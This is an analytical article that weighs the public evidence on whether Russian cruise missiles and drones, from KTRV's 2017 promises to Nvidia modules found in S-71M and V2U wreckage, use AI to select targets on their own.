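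### KTRV's stand in 2017

Army Recognition's *Russia’s Tactical Missiles Corporation Showcasing Kh-59MK Anti-Ship Missile at MAKS 2017* reports that two missiles on the stand came from Raduga, a KTRV design bureau. One was the Kh-59MK, which attacks ships. The article also describes the Kh-59MK2, a modified version for static targets up to 285 km away, but doesn't list it among the exhibits. The Kh-59MK2 wasn't new, as Aviation Week's *Electronic Warfare Systems Top Innovation List At Moscow Air Show* had reported its unveiling at an earlier show, with a guidance system from the older Kh-59.

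The other exhibit, the Kh-58UShKE, homes on the emissions of ground radars, so a radar crew can try to escape it by switching off the transmitter. Raduga had added a thermal-imaging channel as a second way of finding the radar, to help the missile hit one that goes silent near the end of the flight. Army Recognition's description doesn't mention AI.

The new product KTRV advertised was the APR-3ME Grif, an air-launched weapon for hitting submarines as deep as 800 metres. TASS (2017) reported the company's figures for the weapon's size and weight and the speed of the submarines it can hit, but did not mention AI.

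These exhibits don't rule out research, since a company can keep secret work off its stand, but they fit Obnosov's description of a field at an early stage.

Unlike KTRV, the electronics group KRET described a method and its faults. Users of KRET's research program entered settings and a task, launched virtual helicopters and planes, and watched what happened. KRET adviser Vladimir Mikheyev told TASS that, besides the failures already described, some virtual drones stalled over one area or sent back wrong reports. He said KRET would use these mistakes to improve separate components of the "artificial brain". The program was a simulator for studying drones, far from software that anyone could install in a missile.

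### Bendett's estimate in 2018

Nine months after MAKS, Bendett estimated that Russia's annual domestic investment in AI was probably around 700 million rubles ($12.5 million), or about 0.4% of KTRV's 2016 revenue. Forecasters expected private investment to reach 28 billion rubles ($500 million) by 2020, which Bendett thought would still be a fraction of the global total. His estimate relied on public statistics, which may well miss secret military work, so it is better evidence that Russia's AI industry was small than of what KTRV spent on missiles.

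He concluded that Western militaries need not be immediately alarmed, except perhaps about electronic warfare (the jamming and interception of signals). Russian units in Syria, eastern Ukraine and Crimea were recording signals from Western aircraft, ships and missiles, which is the kind of data machine learning needs.

A missile that recognises targets also needs data. Bendett reported that in 2018 Russian experts still hoped AI would provide a "library of goals" to help weapons with recognition and guidance. The Russian word for "goal" also means "target", so they probably meant a library of targets. Bendett also described an official Russian position against losing "meaningful human control", which would, at least in principle, discourage missiles that pick their own targets.

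### The missiles due before 2020

The four cruise missiles that Obnosov promised do not seem to have appeared in public as a family. KTRV instead showed individual weapons over several years, some of which predated his promise.

At MAKS in 2019, Obnosov's company exhibited the Grom-E1, which flies up to 120 km to known coordinates using inertial and satellite navigation, according to Air Recognition. Aviation Week had already described the Grom in its report on the earlier show.

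The Kh-59MKM followed at MAKS in 2021, according to Novichkov's *Russia unveils Kh-59MKM upgrade variant air-to-surface missile*. It attacks stationary targets that are hardened or buried. A KTRV spokesperson told Janes that leaving out the seeker section had made room for a heavier warhead. A missile with no seeker cannot search for a target, so KTRV gave up some of the hardware that autonomous target selection would need.

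The Kh-69, a stealthy cruise missile, fits the promise better. Interfax's *Tactical Missile Corporation shows airborne missiles, satellites at Army 2023* quotes a KTRV statement that lists it among the previous year's new products, which would put its debut two years after the deadline. The version that Russia's arms exporter took to China in 2024 has a range of 290 km and flies 50 to 300 metres above the ground, according to the Russian news site www1.ru (2024). The Russian air force's version may fly further, since exporters often keep ranges just below the 300 km threshold in an international agreement on missile exports.

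Public descriptions generally say the Kh-69 uses inertial and satellite navigation, plus an optical system for the final approach. If that system matches the ground against a stored image, it does the same job as the Tomahawk's picture matching and doesn't choose anything. None of these descriptions connects the Kh-69 to the family Obnosov described, although its range would fit between his 200 km and 400 km missiles.

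### What Obnosov talked about later

In *Boris Obnosov*, a June 2021 interview in New Defence Order. Strategy, Obnosov discussed hypersonic weapons, exports and computer simulation at some length without mentioning AI, and the interviewers didn't ask about it. He came closest when he predicted that "control systems and situational awareness systems" would matter more in future wars than hypersonic weapons. Either kind of system could involve AI, but he explained that commanders need information to know where to concentrate and move forces, which has little to do with a missile's onboard software.

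According to www1.ru (2025), by February 2025 Obnosov was calling hypersonic weapons one of the corporation's main tasks, and he said it was mostly occupied with serial production. His silence on AI is weak evidence, because he would also be silent if the work were secret. But it suggests that he wasn't promoting AI missiles the way he promoted hypersonic ones.

Russian state media were more willing to use the AI label. Sputnik's *Which Russian Weapons Systems Have Built-In AI?* (2023) opened with a minister confirming that the S-350, an air-defence system, had worked in "automatic mode" in Ukraine. Its subject tags include the Oniks anti-ship missile, which a KTRV company developed. But the Oniks entered service long before 2017, so if its programmed guidance counts as AI, Russia already had AI missiles when Obnosov said that the field needed fundamental research.

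### Missiles recovered in Ukraine

Ukrainian military intelligence (known as DIU, GUR or HUR) takes recovered weapons apart and publishes lists of their components. Most of what outsiders know about Russia's newest missiles comes from this work.

Its specialists described the S-71K in April 2026. The United Aircraft Corporation (UAC), the state-owned group that includes the fighter maker Sukhoi, makes the missile, which is apparently UAC's first. Russia built it around a 250 kg Cold War bomb and began using it in late 2025, according to TWZ's *Russia’s Stealthy S-71K Air-Launched Missile Seen In New Detail*. The specialists found that it has "an inertial navigation system based on simple sensors".

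TWZ, an American defence site, thought satellite navigation probably supplements this system, and a rough calculation supports this. At Mach 0.6, or about 200 m/s, the missile needs 25 minutes to cover its range of 300 km. A constant acceleration error of 0.001 m/s² would put it about 1.1 km off course by then, far too much for a 250 kg warhead.

In *Ukraine conflict*, a report for the defence publisher Janes, Udoshi attributes the S-71K's details to Ukrainian intelligence. The press reports are therefore not a second examination.

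TWZ also described the Izdeliye 30, an air-launched cruise missile that Ukrainian intelligence had revealed in March. It has a range of at least 1,500 km, and its designers appear to have reused parts from existing weapons to save money and time. TWZ didn't name the missile's manufacturer or say that it uses AI.

The newest missile in this group, the Filin, is made by NPO Molniya, a company in Obnosov's corporation, KTRV. Russia began firing it at Ukraine in late summer 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Meet Russia’s New Filin Cruise Missile*. Russia says it has a range of 1,200 km, but it is launched from the ground and carries a warhead of only 50 or 100 kg, so it is hardly the JASSM counterpart promised in 2017. Ukrainian intelligence found a Chinese inertial system and a Kometa satellite-navigation module inside. Judging by these parts, its navigation is simpler than that of the Tomahawk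 Block IV, which entered service 22 years earlier.

Militarnyi's *Russia Deploys New Filin Missile* (2026) describes the Filin as part of a Russian trend towards cheap, jet-powered, ground-launched weapons. The war has given Russia a strong reason to want many missiles that can reach known coordinates, which they can do without recognising anything.

### The S-71M

The S-71M Monochrome is the strongest evidence that Russia has since fielded such a missile, but descriptions from April 2026 differ on how it works. TWZ expected a person on the ground to direct it using day and night cameras, including against moving targets. *Russia is developing not just the S-71 cruise missile*, from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, reported that the missile would use a target database to search for and destroy targets without an operator. UNN took this from the website Defense Express, which cited Ukrainian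 intelligence.

Both descriptions could be right if an operator directs the missile while the radio link works and the software takes over when jamming cuts the link. But that is a guess, and in April both outlets were describing what they expected the missile to do.

On 12 August, Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) announced that specialists had identified an Nvidia Jetson Orin in the missile, a small computer used in robots and to process camera images. The agency wrote that the find "may indicate" the use of AI. According to Leong (2026), in *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile*, the module came from the debris of an S-71M, and its markings match a version that can perform up to 157 trillion operations per second.

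That is plenty for image recognition. A medium-sized network that finds objects in pictures might need 100 billion operations per image, or 3 trillion a second at 30 images a second. This is about 2% of the module's rated maximum, which leaves a lot of room even though real programs never reach that maximum.

Dovhaniuk, citing Ukrainian data, reports in *A microcomputer was discovered in the new Russian Monochrome missile* that the American manufacturer made the module in March 2025. The module therefore reached Russia and was installed in a missile within 17 months, despite sanctions.

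Some retellings again went further than the original. The OECD's *Nvidia AI Microcomputer Found in New Russian Missile* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, changed "may indicate" to "strongly implies AI use in the weapon's operation". Dovhaniuk also listed parts of a radar-homing sensor as belonging to the missile, but Ukrainian intelligence had listed them among its other finds, as parts of a sensor for the Geran-2 drone.

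It isn't clear that an S-71M has ever hit anything. TWZ mentioned unconfirmed Russian reports that one struck a Ukrainian rocket launcher in the Chernihiv region, but the Russian military credited a Geran drone with the strike. Sukhoi reportedly received approval in 2024 to produce the S-71. Because the missile isn't KTRV's, even a fully autonomous S-71M would not be evidence that Obnosov's research had succeeded.

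### Drones with image recognition

A 2022 CSIS commentary on AI-enabled weapons in Ukraine concluded that Russia had probably not used any. Since then, there has been more reason to think it has, based on its drones. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, says Russia and Ukraine have been increasing their work on machine vision since at least mid-2023, though it also judged that the battlefield AI revolution was "not here yet".

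The V2U attack drone is the most direct case. Ukrainian intelligence found a Jetson Orin computer in it, and the drone reportedly selects its own targets with image-recognition software, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone*. Russian forces have used it near Sumy, in north-eastern Ukraine. UNN's *The HUR showed the innards of the modernized Shahed-136 with a camera* reported that a modified Shahed-136 shot down in that area carried the same type of computer and a camera.

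The claim that a related Shahed drone, the MS001, identifies targets by itself comes from a Ukrainian military official quoted by Tom's Hardware. Nvidia told the same outlet that its Jetson Orin modules are consumer products for "students, developers, and startups". Nvidia was defending itself, but the modules have so many uses that finding one in a drone is weak evidence of what it does there.

Ukrainian intelligence has also described the Klyn, a drone that flies at up to 300 km/h. Neporada writes in *A microcomputer has been discovered in a new Russian missile* that AI lets the drone detect and attack targets without direct operator control.

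Recognizing a target is easier for a drone than for a cruise missile because the drone flies more slowly. If a camera can identify a vehicle from 1 km away, a drone at 300 km/h has 12 seconds before it arrives, while a missile at 800 km/h has 4.5 seconds. The drone is also cheaper to lose in a test. Success with the V2U would make a similar missile more plausible, but engineers would still have to make the software work at more than twice the speed.

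The new sensor on the Geran-2 deserves as much attention as the Nvidia computers. It detects radar emissions so that the drone can attack air-defence systems and radars. If Russia sends the drone to an area to attack whichever radar it finds, the drone resembles the Israeli Harpy and could choose a target without a neural network. It is an ordinary homing weapon if a person assigns it a particular radar beforehand, though the sensor would look the same in either case.

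| Weapon | What the sources describe | Where the information comes from | Does it choose targets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kh-69 | Low-flying cruise missile with a range of 290 km | Maker and state exporter | Not claimed |
| S-71K | Simple inertial navigation | Ukrainian intelligence, from wreckage | Not claimed |
| Izdeliye 30 | Parts reused from other weapons | Ukrainian intelligence | Not claimed |
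| Filin | Inertial and satellite navigation | Ukrainian intelligence | Not claimed |
| S-71M | Jetson Orin computer | Ukrainian intelligence, from debris | Expected, not observed |
| V2U | Jetson Orin and image recognition | Ukrainian intelligence | Reported, without published proof |
| Modified Shahed-136 (MS series) | Jetson Orin and camera | Ukrainian intelligence and a Ukrainian official | Claimed by the official |
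| Klyn | AI for finding and attacking targets | Ukrainian intelligence | Reported, without published proof |
| Geran-2 with radar sensor | Detects radar emissions | Ukrainian intelligence | Depends on how Russia uses it |

No independent examination has confirmed any of these abilities. Ukrainian intelligence handles the actual parts and publishes photographs of them, so its identification of components is fairly credible. But it also has a motive to publicise Western chips, and it called for stronger sanctions in its August announcement. Still, its wording about the S-71M was more cautious than that of several outlets that repeated its claims.

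### From a circuit board to a decision

Specialists can learn more from missing hardware than from hardware that is present. If a complete missile has no camera, radar or other seeker, it can't find a target by itself, whatever software it runs. Burnt or scattered wreckage is less conclusive because the sensor may have been lost.

A Jetson Orin connected to a camera could do at least four jobs. It could compare the ground with stored pictures to work out the missile's position when satellite signals fail. It could compress video for a distant operator, or keep the missile pointed at an object the operator has marked. It could also search the scene, classify what it finds and start an attack. Only the last is autonomous target selection, and the same circuit board could be used for all four.

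The module's memory would be much better evidence. A readable copy might contain a trained network, a list of the objects it recognises and the instructions the software runs after a match. Those instructions would show whether the software waits for a person's approval. But the memory might be destroyed or encrypted, and the August announcement lists components without mentioning any recovered software.

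A radio in the wreckage would show that an operator could take part, but not that the missile needed one. Seeing an S-71M turn towards a launcher that had arrived ten minutes earlier would not prove that the missile had found the target itself, because a person might have spotted the launcher and sent the order. To rule that out, observers would need to know that the missile had no working radio link at the time and that nobody had given it the launcher's position before takeoff.
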